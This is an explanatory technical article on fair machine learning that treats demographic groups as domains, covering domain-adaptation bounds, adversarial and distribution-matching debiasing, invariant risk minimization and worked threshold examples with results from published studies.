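# Treating demographic groups as domains in fair machine learning: what the approach gains and loses

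## What does it mean to treat a demographic group as a domain?

Fair machine learning studies whether predictive models work equally well for different groups of people, and what to do when they do not. A predictive model takes an input, such as a photograph or a medical record, and guesses a label, such as a diagnosis. It learns to do this from training data, which consist of past inputs and their labels. When the training data include people of different ages, sexes or ancestries, the model often has a higher error rate for some groups than for others. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, predicted hospital deaths from the clinical notes of 25,879 intensive-care patients in Boston. Among patients with cancer, the error rate ranged from 12% in one ethnic group to 30% in another.

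A model trained on photographs tends to do badly on sketches, and a model trained on one hospital's scans tends to do badly on another's. Computer scientists call each such source of data a domain, and they have built many methods for adapting a model from one domain to another. Treating each demographic group as a domain lets researchers use these methods to try to make models fairer.

### Putting the group where the domain was

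The survey *Domain Generalization* (2021) defines a domain as a joint distribution P(X,Y), where X is the input and Y the label. A joint distribution gives the probability of every combination of input and label, and it factors in two ways:

P(X,Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X) = P(Y) · P(X|Y)

Here P(X) is how common each input is, and P(Y|X) is how probable each label is for someone with that input. P(Y) is how common each label is, and P(X|Y) is how common each input is among people who share a label. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) adds the condition that the possible inputs and labels stay the same across domains and only the probabilities change. Demographic groups usually meet this condition, though a questionnaire that asks only women about pregnancy would break it.

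In *Fairness Meets Cross-Domain Learning*, Iurada, Bucci and colleagues (2024) explicitly substitute demographic groups for domains. In a cross-domain problem, each example has an input x, a label y and a domain label d, which might be 0 for a photograph and 1 for a sketch. In a fairness problem, the third item is instead a sensitive attribute a, which might be 0 for a man and 1 for a woman. They convert one problem into the other by "simply switching d with a", then run 14 cross-domain methods on images of faces and patients. The switch requires no new mathematics, which is much of its appeal. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020) state in a footnote to *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* that they use "domains", "environments" and "groups" interchangeably.

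The idea arose in representation learning, the study of the internal features that a neural network computes from its input. Ganin and colleagues had trained networks whose features revealed as little as possible about the domain. According to *Discovering Fair Representations in the Data Domain* (Quadrianto, Sharmanska and Thomas, 2018), Edwards and Storkey then recognized that demographic groups could be treated as the domains, and applied this method, adversarial representation learning, to fairness. In text classification, researchers began to treat an author's age or gender much as they had treated the topic or source of a text, which they called user factor adaptation. In medicine, a study of cancer data transferred what a model had learned from a well-sampled ancestry group to smaller ones. The approach is still in use. *FAST-CAD* (2025) applies it across age and gender groups in stroke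 diagnosis, and the review *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* (2026) describes work in which a model has to adapt to groups one at a time as they arrive.

### What data each setting needs

Methods for moving between domains differ mainly in what they require during training. *A Brief Review of Domain Adaptation* (2020) distinguishes domain adaptation, which needs data from the target domain, from domain generalization, which trains without it.

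| Setting | Training data | Goal | Example with groups as domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised domain adaptation | Labelled source data, unlabelled target data | Work in the target domain | Diagnoses for men, scans without diagnoses for women |
| Supervised domain adaptation | Labelled source data, some labelled target data | Work in the target domain | Many diagnoses for men, a few for women |
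| Domain generalization | Usually labelled data from several domains, none from the target | Work in an unseen domain | Diagnoses for four age bands, patients from a fifth |
| Multi-domain learning | Labelled data from every domain, with the domain marked | Work well in all of them | Diagnoses for men and for women |

Iurada and colleagues treat demographic groups as domains in the supervised adaptation setting, because a fairness dataset normally has labels for every group. But fairness work normally aims for good predictions for everyone, which makes multi-domain learning the closest match. The choice of setting matters in practice because applying an unsupervised method to a labeled group discards its labels.

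Domain generalization fits when a group is missing from the training data. It also shares an aim with fairness, as *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) points out, because its methods try to limit the worst-case error across all domains. But *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (2021) defines the problem so that no two training domains have the same joint distribution. This is a safe assumption for photographs and sketches, whereas for two neighbouring age bands it is an empirical claim that holds for some tasks and perhaps not for others.

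Most of these methods also require group labels, which can be missing or illegal to collect. Creager and colleagues therefore use an algorithm to divide the training data, choosing the division on which an ordinary model's predictions are least consistent. When a model had to classify online comments as toxic or harmless, this approach raised accuracy on the worst-served group from 61.6% to 67.0%. A comparable method that used the true group labels reached 69.8%. The division that worked best separated toxic comments from harmless ones, so its parts were not demographic groups. The result is also optimistic because the researchers used group labels to tune all the methods.

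The two simplest options are opposite extremes. A pooled model trains on everyone's data without distinguishing the groups, while separate models each train on one group's data. Separate models need the group attribute at prediction time as well as in training, and each has fewer examples to learn from. Chen and colleagues tried separate classifiers in preliminary work and found that error rates rose in every group, which they attributed to the smaller samples. Most domain methods aim for a middle position, using what the groups have in common while allowing for their differences.

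### The other meaning of "domain"

Many papers on fairness and domain adaptation address a different problem, in which a domain is a hospital, an imaging device or an application. Each domain contains all the demographic groups, and researchers ask whether a model that treats the groups alike in one domain will also do so in another. Readers can usually tell the two problems apart by checking whether a single domain could contain both men and women.

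For this second problem, Schumann, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Machine Learning Fairness across Domains*, show that unfairness in the target domain is at most unfairness in the source domain plus some amount ε. To bound ε, they compare each group's members in the source with the same group's members in the target, and give both groups' comparisons equal weight. An ordinary domain-adaptation bound compares the two domains as wholes, so a small minority group hardly affects it.

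Tian, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *FairDomain*, use two techniques for photographing the retina as their domains. They collected both kinds of image from the same patients, 10,000 for each of two tasks, so that a change in the mix of patients could not explain a change in fairness. Differences between groups grew when models moved from one technique to the other. They also object to earlier studies that treated patient age groups as domain shifts, calling the assumption impractical because shifts in medical data typically come from imaging technology. This is a good objection to a study that uses age bands as a stand-in for a change of clinic, but it has little bearing on a study of why a model works less well for old patients than for young ones in the same clinic, because there the age groups are the subject of study.

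A method can solve one of these problems without solving the other. *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2021) simulated a flu diagnosis in which the domains were data-collection sites and the groups were adults and children. A standard adaptation method kept accuracy steady as the sites grew more different, but it made the two age groups' error rates more unequal. Adding a fairness constraint during training corrected this in the simulation. Newer work sometimes combines both meanings of "domain". *Fair Domain Generalization* (Lian, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of facial expressions: the training domains are four age bands from 10 upwards, the unseen domain is children under 10, and fairness means equal performance across perceived race. The face benchmark *Face4FairShifts* (2025) uses only the second meaning, with visual domains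 held out one at a time.

### How two groups can differ

A joint distribution can be factored into P(X) and P(Y|X), and groups can differ in one factor but not the other. Under covariate shift, P(X) differs between groups and P(Y|X) does not. Some inputs are more common in one group, but a given input has the same label probabilities in both. Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Adaptation meets Individual Fairness. And they get along*, give the example of wedding photographs. Brides in Western countries typically wear white, and a model trained mostly on Western pictures may fail to recognise a bride in another colour. People can recognise both, so a single rule could work for all the pictures. A model that fails either cannot express that rule or has learned a cruder one. If the model can express the right rule and the training data are sufficient to find it, covariate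 shift by itself does no harm.

Concept shift is a difference in P(Y|X). In Singh and colleagues' flu example, flu affects body temperature differently in children and adults, so the same temperature reading can imply different chances of flu. A rule based on temperature alone therefore cannot be right for both age groups.

Groups also differ in their base rates, the share of people whose true label is positive. In the 1994 US census data that many fairness papers use, the label is whether a person's income is above $50,000. Creager and colleagues report a base rate of 31% for non-Black men, 19% for Black men, 11% for non-Black women and 6% for Black women. Covariate shift can produce unequal base rates if one group has more people with inputs that point to a positive label. Concept shift can also produce them if the same inputs point to different labels in different groups, so we can't tell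 from the base rates alone which kind of shift occurred.

Label shift is the special case in which base rates differ between groups but P(X|Y) does not. Suppose a symptom is nine times as common among the sick as among the healthy in both groups. If 10% of one group are sick, the odds that a member with the symptom is sick are 1/9 × 9 = 1, or a 50% chance. If 50% of the other group are sick, the odds are nine to one, or a 90% chance. Label shift therefore also produces concept shift whenever the input doesn't fully determine the label.

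Equal base rates don't guarantee equal error rates either. In Chen and colleagues' intensive-care data, 10.3% of Hispanic patients and 10.9% of Black patients died, but the model's error rates for the two groups were very different.

### An example with two thresholds

A gap between groups can appear with no fault in the data. In an artificial example, group A has 900 people and group B has 100, with scores spread uniformly from 0 to 100 in both groups. The true label is positive for scores above 50 in group A and above 60 in group B, so the base rates are 50% and 40%. There is no covariate shift, because the scores have the same distribution in both groups, but there is concept shift, because a score between 50 and 60 means a positive label in A and a negative one in B.

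Suppose that a pooled model has to pick one threshold t and predict a positive label for everyone above it. For t between 50 and 60, the model is wrong about members of A who score between 50 and t, and about members of B who score between t and 60. The error rates, in per cent, are

A: t − 50  B: 60 − t  everyone: 0.9(t − 50) + 0.1(60 − t) = 0.8t − 39

Between 50 and 60, the overall error grows by 0.8 points for every point added to the threshold. Going below 50 or above 60 adds errors in both groups. The best single threshold is therefore 50, with 0% error for A, 10% for B and 1% overall.

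Concept shift makes some error unavoidable. At every threshold between 50 and 60, the two groups' error rates add up to 10 percentage points. Imbalance determines which group bears that error. With 500 people in each group, all thresholds from 50 to 60 would have the same overall error of 5%, and the data would give no reason to favour A. Even with 501 people in A and 499 in B, the best threshold is 50, and B bears all 10 points. If both groups had the same true threshold, their sizes would not matter. Collecting data on ten times as many people in the same proportions would not help, because the best threshold would stay the same.

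### Measuring the gap

Whether this result counts as unfair depends on the measure. ŷ denotes the model's prediction. The true positive rate is the share of truly positive people whom the model predicts to be positive, and the false positive rate is the share of truly negative people whom it predicts to be positive. The table applies the usual measures to the shared threshold of 50 and to separate thresholds of 50 for A and 60 for B.

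| Measure | What it asks | Shared threshold | Separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Equal shares of positive predictions, P(ŷ=1\|a) | Holds: 50% and 50% | Fails: 50% and 40% |
| Equal opportunity | Equal true positive rates, P(ŷ=1\|y=1,a) | Holds: 100% and 100% | Holds |
| Equalized odds | Equal true positive and false positive rates | Fails: false positive rates of 0% and 17% | Holds |
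| Accuracy gap | Difference in accuracy between groups | 10 points | 0 points |
| Worst-group accuracy | Accuracy for the group served least well | 90% | 100% |

The shared threshold passes two of the tests, even though all of its errors are in group B. The separate thresholds produce no errors but fail demographic parity, as any perfect predictor must when base rates differ. The term "group gap" is therefore ambiguous unless the writer names the measure, and sometimes also the paper that defines it. For example, Schumann and colleagues define equal opportunity by false positive rates, and the shared threshold fails under that definition.

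Measures of difference have a further weakness, which Iurada and colleagues illustrate with a model that predicts a positive label for everyone. Its true positive and false positive rates are 100% for every group, so it satisfies both equal opportunity and equalized odds even though it is useless. One could also close the accuracy gap in the example by flipping a random tenth of the predictions for group A. Both groups would then have 10% error, and nobody in B would be better off. Worst-group accuracy detects this levelling down because it stays at 90%. However, it can improve even as the gap widens, if the better-served group improves more. Iurada and colleagues conclude that a fair comparison of methods has to look at accuracy and differences together.

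Creager and colleagues match several of these measures with counterparts among domain methods. Demographic parity requires predictions to be independent of the group, and early adversarial methods require the same independence from the domain. Equalized odds requires that independence among people with the same true label, as do some later domain methods. In domain generalization, the choice of requirement depends on the data the model is likely to be used on, whereas in fairness it depends on a judgement about what equal treatment means in the particular case. A method taken from the domain literature does not supply that judgement.

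### Bias, variance and noise

A measure gives the size of a gap and leaves its cause open. Chen and colleagues offer a way to look for the cause. They imagine drawing many training sets from the same population and training a model on each. The main prediction for a person is the majority vote of those models, and the optimal prediction is the one with the lowest possible error given the person's input and group. Each group's average error then divides into three parts:

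- **Bias** is the error that comes from the main prediction departing from the optimal one.
- **Variance** is the error that comes from single models departing from the main prediction.
- **Noise** is the error that remains even in the optimal prediction.

The gap between groups A and B is the absolute value of the summed differences:

gap = |(noise A − noise B) + (bias A − bias B) + (variance A − variance B)|

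For yes-or-no labels, variance reduces error where the main prediction is wrong, because a model that departs from that prediction is right. *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (2022) later used the same kind of division for image classifiers.

Each part has its own remedy. A difference in bias suggests that the model is too rigid to fit both groups, and the remedy is a more flexible model. A difference in variance often comes from a small sample of one group, and the remedy is more data from that group. A difference in noise suggests that the recorded inputs predict the outcome less well in one group, and the remedy is to record new variables, because more of the same data will not help. Chen and colleagues prove that when noise differs and no new information is available, a model can reach a gap of zero only by taking on extra bias or variance, which makes some people's predictions worse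 than they need to be.

Whether a gap counts as bias or noise depends on which variables the optimal predictor may use. In the two-threshold example, the score and the group together determine the label, so there is no noise. The 10 points of error in group B are bias, and a second threshold removes them. If the law forbids using the group attribute, however, the same 10 points become noise, because nine in ten people with a score of 55 belong to A and the best guess for anyone with that score is a positive label. The remedy for noise is to record the missing variable, but here that variable is the group itself. Chen and colleagues let the optimal predictor use the group in their definitions but leave the group out of the classifiers in their experiments. This mismatch is harmless only if there is no concept shift.

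Separate thresholds add some variance. If the learner places each threshold midway between the highest negative score and the lowest positive score in the sample, it will miss the true value by about half a point on average in B, with 100 people, and by about a twentieth of a point in A, with 900. The resulting error in B is around 0.5%, which is small compared with the 10% error that separate thresholds remove. The added error could be far larger with noisy labels, or with thousands of parameters to estimate instead of one.

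Real data show a mixture of causes. On the census income task, Chen and colleagues found that the gap between men and women in false negatives (high earners the model classified as low earners) shrank by 40% when the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. That part of the gap was presumably due to variance. Their fitted curves suggest that about 4 percentage points would remain with unlimited data. Some of the remainder seems to come from executive and managerial jobs, where the model missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men. The authors suspect that the recorded variables explain managers' pay better for men than for women, and propose finer job categories.

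In the intensive-care data, a group's size was a poor guide to how well the model performed on it. Hispanic patients had the lowest error, although they made up 3.4% of the sample and White patients made up 71%.

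## Does making groups indistinguishable to the model reduce disparities?

Many domain methods assume that a model will work equally well in two domains if its internal features look the same in both. For groups of people, this means training a network whose features don't reveal, for example, someone's gender or age. Researchers call such features an invariant representation. The main argument for them is a theorem about how much worse a model can do in a new domain.

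### The bound behind alignment

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit on the error that a model makes in a target domain. With group A as the source and group B as the target, the limit is

error in B ≤ error in A + ½ d(A,B) + λ

The bound holds for every model in a chosen class, such as all thresholds on a score. Ordinary training on A's data reduces the error in A. Any two models in the class disagree on some share of A's members and some share of B's. The largest difference between these two shares, over all pairs of models, is half the distance d(A,B). The term λ is the lowest sum of the two groups' errors that any single model in the class can reach. The full theorem adds a term for sampling error, which shrinks as the samples grow.

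To prove the bound, let h be the model in question and h* the single model that reaches λ. In B, the error of h is at most the error of h* plus the share of people on whom h and h* disagree. That share is at most ½ d larger than in A. The two models can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their disagreement in A is at most the sum of their errors in A. Adding these up gives the bound.

Estimating the distance requires no diagnoses or other labels. Ben-David and colleagues mark every member of A with 0 and every member of B with 1, and train a classifier to tell them apart. If its error rates in the two groups are e(A) and e(B), the estimated distance is 2 × (1 − e(A) − e(B)). The distance is 2 if the classifier is perfect and 0 if it can only guess, because its error rates then add up to 1. Strictly, the classifier has to come from the set of disagreements between pairs of models,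 so using an ordinary classifier is an approximation. When the domains are demographic groups, the classifier predicts a person's sex or age band from a scan or a text.

Alignment methods concentrate on the distance because it can be measured without labels and a neural network can reduce it by changing its features. Computing λ requires labels from both domains, which the usual adaptation problem lacks, so researchers assume that λ is small.

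Aligning the groups can still fail, because λ also depends on the features. Suppose that half of all men and half of all women are sick, and an encoder outputs 1 for sick men and healthy women and 0 for everyone else. The output is 1 for half of each group, so the groups are perfectly aligned. But any rule that is right about all the men is wrong about all the women, and λ is 100%. Alignment alone does not prevent this, but labels from both groups do, because the errors among women would show up in training. Fairness datasets usually have such labels, which removes the danger but also much of the original reason for alignment, because with labels from B, one can measure and reduce B's error directly.

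The bound is still useful for fairness because it also holds with A and B swapped, so the two groups' error rates differ by at most ½ d + λ. If λ is small, aligned features guarantee a small accuracy gap.

### Adversarial training, step by step

*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) builds the classifier that tells domains apart into the network itself, and *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) uses the same design. The network has an encoder, which turns an input x into features z, and a label predictor, which guesses the label y from z. A third part, the domain classifier or group discriminator, guesses the group a from the same z. Each training step then goes as follows:

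1. The encoder computes features for a batch of people from both groups.
2. The label predictor guesses their labels, and a label loss L(y) measures how wrong the guesses are.
3. The discriminator guesses their groups, and a group loss L(a) measures how wrong those guesses are.
4. The label predictor's weights change so as to lower L(y), and the discriminator's weights change so as to lower L(a).
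5. The encoder's weights change so as to lower L(y) and raise L(a).

The opposite treatment of L(a) in the last two steps comes from a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the discriminator. Networks learn by sending gradients backwards from the output, and a gradient indicates how a change in each weight would change the loss. The reversal layer passes features forward unaltered, but multiplies the gradients by −w on their way back. The encoder and label predictor therefore minimize the combined loss

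L(y) − w · L(a)

while the discriminator minimizes L(a). A weight w of zero gives ordinary training, and a larger weight puts more emphasis on hiding the group. In the original setting, L(y) covers only the source domain. When both groups have labels, it can cover everyone.

If this succeeds completely, z has the same distribution in both groups, and so does any prediction computed from z. The model then satisfies demographic parity. *Provably Fair Representations* (2017) gives a tight limit on the parity gap when z still carries some information about the group. Any yes-or-no decision can also serve as a guess at the group. If a decision is positive for 60% of A and 40% of B, then guessing "A" for every positive decision and "B" for every negative one is right for 60% of each group. So if no classifier can identify the group from the features with more than 60% accuracy in a balanced sample,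 no decision based on those features can have a parity gap above 20 points.

### Matching distributions without a discriminator

A penalty can also compare the groups' features directly. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses a kernel, a function that scores how similar two people's features are. The squared MMD is the average similarity of pairs within A, plus the average within B, minus twice the average for mixed pairs. With a suitable kernel, it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Correlation alignment is simpler and compares the groups' covariance matrices, which record how much each feature varies and how pairs of features vary together. It can therefore miss differences that don't affect the covariances, such as a higher average in one group.

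Neither penalty requires training a second network, but both compare separate groups, which is awkward for a continuous attribute like age. Quadrianto and colleagues use a related measure, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion. It uses MMD to compare the joint distribution of the features and the attribute with the distribution they would have if they were independent. This works for exact ages and for several attributes at once.

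### Alignment within each label

All the methods so far align everyone in A with everyone in B. When base rates differ, this moves the features of some sick members of one group towards those of healthy members of the other. Label-conditional alignment instead compares positives with positives and negatives with negatives. *DART* (2018), a method for adapting image classifiers, does this by multiplying the features by the label before passing them to the discriminator. With a yes-or-no label, this puts the features in one of two slots, so the discriminator compares examples that have the same label. *DART* has no labels in the target domain, so it uses the network's own predictions there, and a wrong prediction puts an image in the wrong slot. This problem doesn't arise when labels are available for every group.

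Fairness researchers moved in the same direction. As Quadrianto and colleagues recount, Edwards and Storkey designed their 2015 adversarial method to achieve demographic parity. In 2017, Beutel and colleagues showed that the same algorithm could produce equal opportunity (equal true positive rates) if the discriminator received data only from people with positive labels. In 2018, Madras and colleagues used a discriminator that takes the label into account, and aimed to learn features that could be reused for other tasks.

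Quadrianto and colleagues apply their penalty among people with positive labels. On the census income task, it reduced the difference in true positive rates between men and women from 9.2 to 5.6 points, while accuracy fell from 85.1% to 84.2%. Beutel's adversarial features gave a similar difference of 5.9 points, but an accuracy of only 81.8%. The differences had a spread of 2.3 to 4.6 points, so the penalty's advantage over Beutel's features in accuracy is clearer than any advantage in fairness. Quadrianto's method also keeps the new features in the form of the original data, so people can see what changed. On the census data, it obscured whether someone was a husband or a wife, among other things.

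### An example with nothing to align

In the example with two thresholds (50 for group A and 60 for group B), the scores have the same distribution in both groups. A discriminator therefore cannot use them to distinguish the groups, and the MMD and covariance penalties are zero before training begins. The best single threshold is still 50, and B's error is still 10%.

The Ben-David bound allows this result. The error in A and the distance between the groups are both zero, but λ, the lowest sum of the two groups' errors at any threshold, is 10%, so the bound limits B's error only to 10%. Alignment targets only the distance, and the whole limit here comes from λ.

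(The example also shows a trap in reading a discriminator's accuracy. With 900 people in A and 100 in B, always guessing "A" is right 90% of the time. Chance performance is 50% only in a balanced sample.)

Label-conditional alignment does detect a difference here, because a fifth of A's positives score between 50 and 60 and none of B's do. But if the encoder sees only the score, removing this difference makes the score useless. Equal true positive rates require the model to treat people who score between 50 and 60 like those who score above 60. Equal false positive rates require it to treat them like those who score below 50. To meet both requirements, the model has to treat everyone alike. Its error is then lowest if it predicts a negative label for everyone, which is wrong for 50% of A and 40% of B.

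If the encoder also receives the group, it can output 1 for anyone above their own group's threshold and 0 for anyone below it. Positives then have the same feature value in both groups, and so do negatives, so a single rule applied to that feature makes no errors. But the feature is 1 for 50% of A and 40% of B, so a method that aligns the groups' overall feature distributions would penalize it even though it closes the gap.

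### What demographic parity costs

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, put a number on this conflict. They proved that if a model satisfies demographic parity, the two groups' error rates must sum to at least the difference between their base rates. A group's error rate can't be smaller than the difference between its base rate and its share of positive predictions. Under parity that share is the same number p for both groups, so in the example with two thresholds the errors sum to at least

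|50 − p| + |40 − p| ≥ 10 percentage points

Shared thresholds of 50 and 55 both meet this limit exactly, the first with all 10 points of error in B and the second with 5 in each group. The theorem sets the minimum sum of the two error rates but doesn't determine how it is divided, so at least one group must have an error rate of at least half the difference in base rates. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) notes that this could be large in criminal justice, and offers accuracy parity, meaning equal error rates, as an alternative that a perfect predictor would satisfy.

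Under partial parity, the minimum sum of errors is lower than under full parity by the gap that remains between the groups' shares of positive predictions. In the example, separate thresholds leave a gap of 10 points, which brings the minimum to zero.

Zhao and Gordon also show that the accuracy gap is at most the sum of three terms: the noise in the two groups' labels, the distance between the groups' distributions, and the share of people on whom the groups' best rules disagree. When the labels contain little noise and the same rule is best for both groups, alignment does lead to equal accuracy. These conditions are close to the condition that λ is small.

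To test their theory, they trained a network on the census income task with different weights on the group loss. They report the sum and the difference of the groups' errors, and the table gives each group's error rate, calculated from these.

| Weight on group loss | Error, men | Error, women | Difference in error | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5% | 8.0% | 11.5 points | 18.9 points |
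| 0.1 | 19.7% | 8.1% | 11.6 points | 19.0 points |
| 1 | 19.6% | 9.0% | 10.6 points | 11.3 points |
| 5 | 20.1% | 9.5% | 10.6 points | 3.2 points |
| 50 | 23.6% | 12.4% | 11.2 points | 2.8 points |

A weight of 5 seems like a good tradeoff for anyone who wants demographic parity, since it removed most of the parity gap and raised the overall error by less than a point. But the method did almost nothing to equalize accuracy. The difference in error stayed near 11 points, and error rose for both groups. At a weight of 50, the model made more errors on women than a rule that predicts a low income for every woman, which would be wrong for the 11.3% who earned more.

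The results are consistent with Zhao and Gordon's theory, as they say, but the lower bound explains little of the increase in error. The base rates differ by 19.7 points, and the two groups' error rates already summed to 27.5 points without alignment, so the theorem allowed parity without additional errors. The additional errors presumably came from the training method, or from useful information that the encoder discarded along with information about sex.

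### Groups that a new classifier can still identify

Adversarial training can also fail to hide the group. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained networks to classify tweets, either by sentiment or by whether they mentioned another user. They also trained a discriminator to predict the tweet author's race, gender or age from the networks' features. In every case, the discriminator's accuracy settled at around 50%, which was chance because the data were balanced.

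They then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, with the same architecture and on the same tweets, to identify the attribute. In the sentiment task, it identified race with 56.0% accuracy, compared with 64.5% when the encoder had trained without a discriminator. On new tweets, the 56.0% figure rose to 59.7%. In the mention task, adversarial training lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 63.1% for race, from 60.1% to 58.5% for gender and from 59.4% to 57.3% for age. Adversarial training had removed some of the information about race, but very little about gender and age.

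The discriminator's failure during training was misleading because the encoder kept changing. A discriminator can be at chance because it is out of date, while a new classifier has time to learn from fixed features. Both the Ben-David distance and the limit on the parity gap depend on the best possible classifier, and a discriminator's accuracy during training is weak evidence of how well that classifier would do. Elazar and Goldberg also suspect that rare words contribute, since words strongly associated with one group may appear too seldom for training to neutralize them.

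Researchers tried larger discriminators, different weights on the group loss and several discriminators at once. Five discriminators reduced the recovery of race in the sentiment task to 54.8%, but with ten the network could no longer learn the main task. No setting worked best for every attribute. The race labels made this a hard test because an earlier project had inferred them partly from the words in the tweets.

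How much this affects disparities is less clear. By the reasoning above, decisions based on these features could have a parity gap of 12 points with 56% recovery and 26 points with 63.1% recovery. The sentiment classifier itself may use the leftover information much less.

A later method did better on some of the same data. In *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification*, Basu Roy Chowdhury, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) train the encoder to make the discriminator uncertain. Making it wrong is a poor goal when there are only two groups, because a discriminator that is always wrong reveals the group as well as one that is always right. They added a small network, the scrubber, after the language model BERT and again tested the features with a new classifier. The classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 48.6 for gender and 50.5 for age, where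 random guessing gives 50. For race, it fell from 81.7 to 58.2, still above chance. Accuracy on sentiment dropped from 76.4% to 72.9%.

Hiding one attribute didn't hide another. On a subset of tweets labeled for both age and gender, scrubbing only age still left the score for gender at 62.6. Scrubbing both brought the scores down to about 54. If a new classifier fails to recover an attribute, that is only evidence about classifiers of that kind, and a stronger one might find more.

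### A favourable result in simulated patients

In *FAST-CAD*, a recent stroke study, alignment accompanied better predictions. Its system diagnoses stroke from video and speech, and combines adversarial training with a method that gives more weight to the subgroup with the highest loss. The researchers divided 2,430 subjects into 12 subgroups by age, gender and whether they were sitting or lying down. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random stroke case above a random case without stroke. The complete system had an AUC of 92.5% and a gap of 3.1 points between the best and worst subgroups. Without adversarial training, the AUC was 90.3% and the gap was 5.6 points.

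However, the subjects were digital humans rendered with a game engine. Neurologists rarely recognized them as artificial, but the designers of a simulation still decide what a stroke looks like in each group. If they animate the same facial droop on young and old faces, one rule fits everyone, λ is close to zero, and alignment can do little damage. Real patients' symptoms may vary more between groups. The researchers did test the complete system on 860 participants recorded in other conditions, where AUC was 85.1% overall and 81.9% in the worst subgroup. But they compared it with rival systems, so the results don't show how much adversarial training contributed.

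New classifiers identified age band with 33.3% accuracy and gender with 50.0%, which the researchers take as proof that the features no longer contain information about either. But 39.4% of the subjects were aged 35 to 60 and 59.8% were male, so always guessing the most common category would be more accurate. The figures support the claim only if the test samples were balanced by age band and gender.

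*FAST-CAD* also guarantees in theory that the worst group's error is at most the sum of the average error, a term that is zero when the features contain no information about the group, and a remainder γ. In the two-threshold example the second term is zero, so γ must be at least 9 points, the gap between the average error and B's error, and alignment does not affect γ.

### Requiring the same prediction from the same features

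Invariant risk minimization (IRM) drops the requirement that features be equally common in every group. It seeks features for which the same predictor works best in every training environment, or domain. If a disease is more common among older people, its signs can be more common in their features too, but a given sign must indicate the same chance of disease at every age.

Alignment equalizes P(z) across groups, label-conditional alignment equalizes P(z|y), and IRM aims to equalize P(y|z). Creager and colleagues connected this last condition to a fairness criterion called group sufficiency, which requires that people with the same risk score have the same chance of a positive label, regardless of group. Under covariate shift, the original inputs already meet this condition, so there is no reason to discard group information.

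Group sufficiency conflicts with equalized odds, the goal of label-conditional alignment. Zhao and Gordon cite a theorem by Chouldechova showing that yes-or-no predictions can't satisfy both when base rates differ between groups and the model makes any errors. Choosing between the two methods therefore also means choosing between two ideas of fairness.

IRM can't solve the two-threshold example from the score alone. It requires each feature value to correspond to the same chance of a positive label in both groups. Any features computed from the score have the same distribution in both groups, so this requirement could be met only if the base rates were equal, and they are not. As with label-conditional alignment, the encoder needs access to group membership.

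The exact IRM problem is too hard to solve for neural networks, so the practical version adds a penalty to the ordinary loss. It multiplies the model's output by a dummy number fixed at 1 and checks, in each environment, whether changing that number slightly would lower the loss. If it would, the predictor isn't optimal in that environment, and the penalty grows with the square of the loss's gradient with respect to the dummy number.

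Adragna, Creager and colleagues, in *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning*, tested this version on the task of recognizing toxic online comments. The sensitive attribute was whether a comment was about a particular group, such as Muslims. In each environment, half the comments were toxic and half were about the group. The mention of the group matched the toxicity label for 80% and 90% of comments in the two training environments but only 10% in the test environment, so a model that had learned to treat the mention as a sign of toxicity would do very badly in the test. Every environment contained comments about the group and comments about other things, so the environments were not themselves demographic groups.

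The table compares IRM with ordinary training in the test environment. The equalized-odds gap is the average of the differences in false positive and false negative rates.

| Group mentioned | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, IRM | Equalized-odds gap, ordinary | Equalized-odds gap, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 48.2% | 58.1% | 49.6 points | 29.8 points |
| Muslim | 48.6% | 57.0% | 48.8 points | 32.5 points |
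| LGBTQ | 55.7% | 60.5% | 38.2 points | 23.6 points |
| Neurodiverse | 63.0% | 62.5% | 26.9 points | 25.0 points |

IRM considerably reduced the gap for three of the four groups and raised accuracy for the same three, but it lowered accuracy by 3 to 6 points on data that resembled the training environments. When the researchers gave the models an explicit indicator of which comments mentioned the group, accuracy in the test environment fell by a further 8 to 16 points with ordinary training and 2 to 6 points with IRM. This supports the explanation that IRM relied less on whether a comment mentioned the group.

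The absolute results are weak, though. Random guessing would be right half the time, and Adragna and colleagues estimate that a model that completely ignored the misleading correlation could reach about 80% accuracy. They also used what they call an oracle strategy, choosing the training settings using the test environment, so the figures are probably optimistic for both methods.

Adragna and colleagues then investigated which features IRM had found. They represented each comment by either the sum or the average of its word vectors. The two point in the same direction, so they should have the same meaning, but the sum tends to be larger for longer comments. With sums, IRM reached 62.3% in the test environment. With averages, it fell to 50.0%, and it did no better on data like the training data. The stable feature was apparently comment length, which satisfied IRM's condition because it was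 related to toxicity in the same way in all of these environments, even though length doesn't make a comment toxic. They expect a rule based on length to work less well on Twitter, which limits message length.

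## When should each group have its own parameters?

Alignment removes information about the group from a model's features. The opposite strategy keeps that information and gives each group some parameters of its own. In the two-threshold example, where the true threshold is 50 for group A and 60 for group B, one extra parameter is enough, because a model with a threshold for each group makes no errors. Most real models have thousands or millions of parameters, and any parameter that a group doesn't share must be estimated from that group's data alone. The methods in this section differ mainly in how much of the model the groups share.

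### A shared copy and a copy for each group

The simplest method changes only the input. Daumé (2009), in *Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation*, which first appeared in 2007, makes several copies of every feature: one that all domains share and one for each domain. If x is a person's list of features and 0 is an equally long list of zeros, the new inputs are

A: (x, x, 0)  B: (x, 0, x)

An ordinary learning algorithm then trains on these longer inputs. With K groups there are K + 1 copies.

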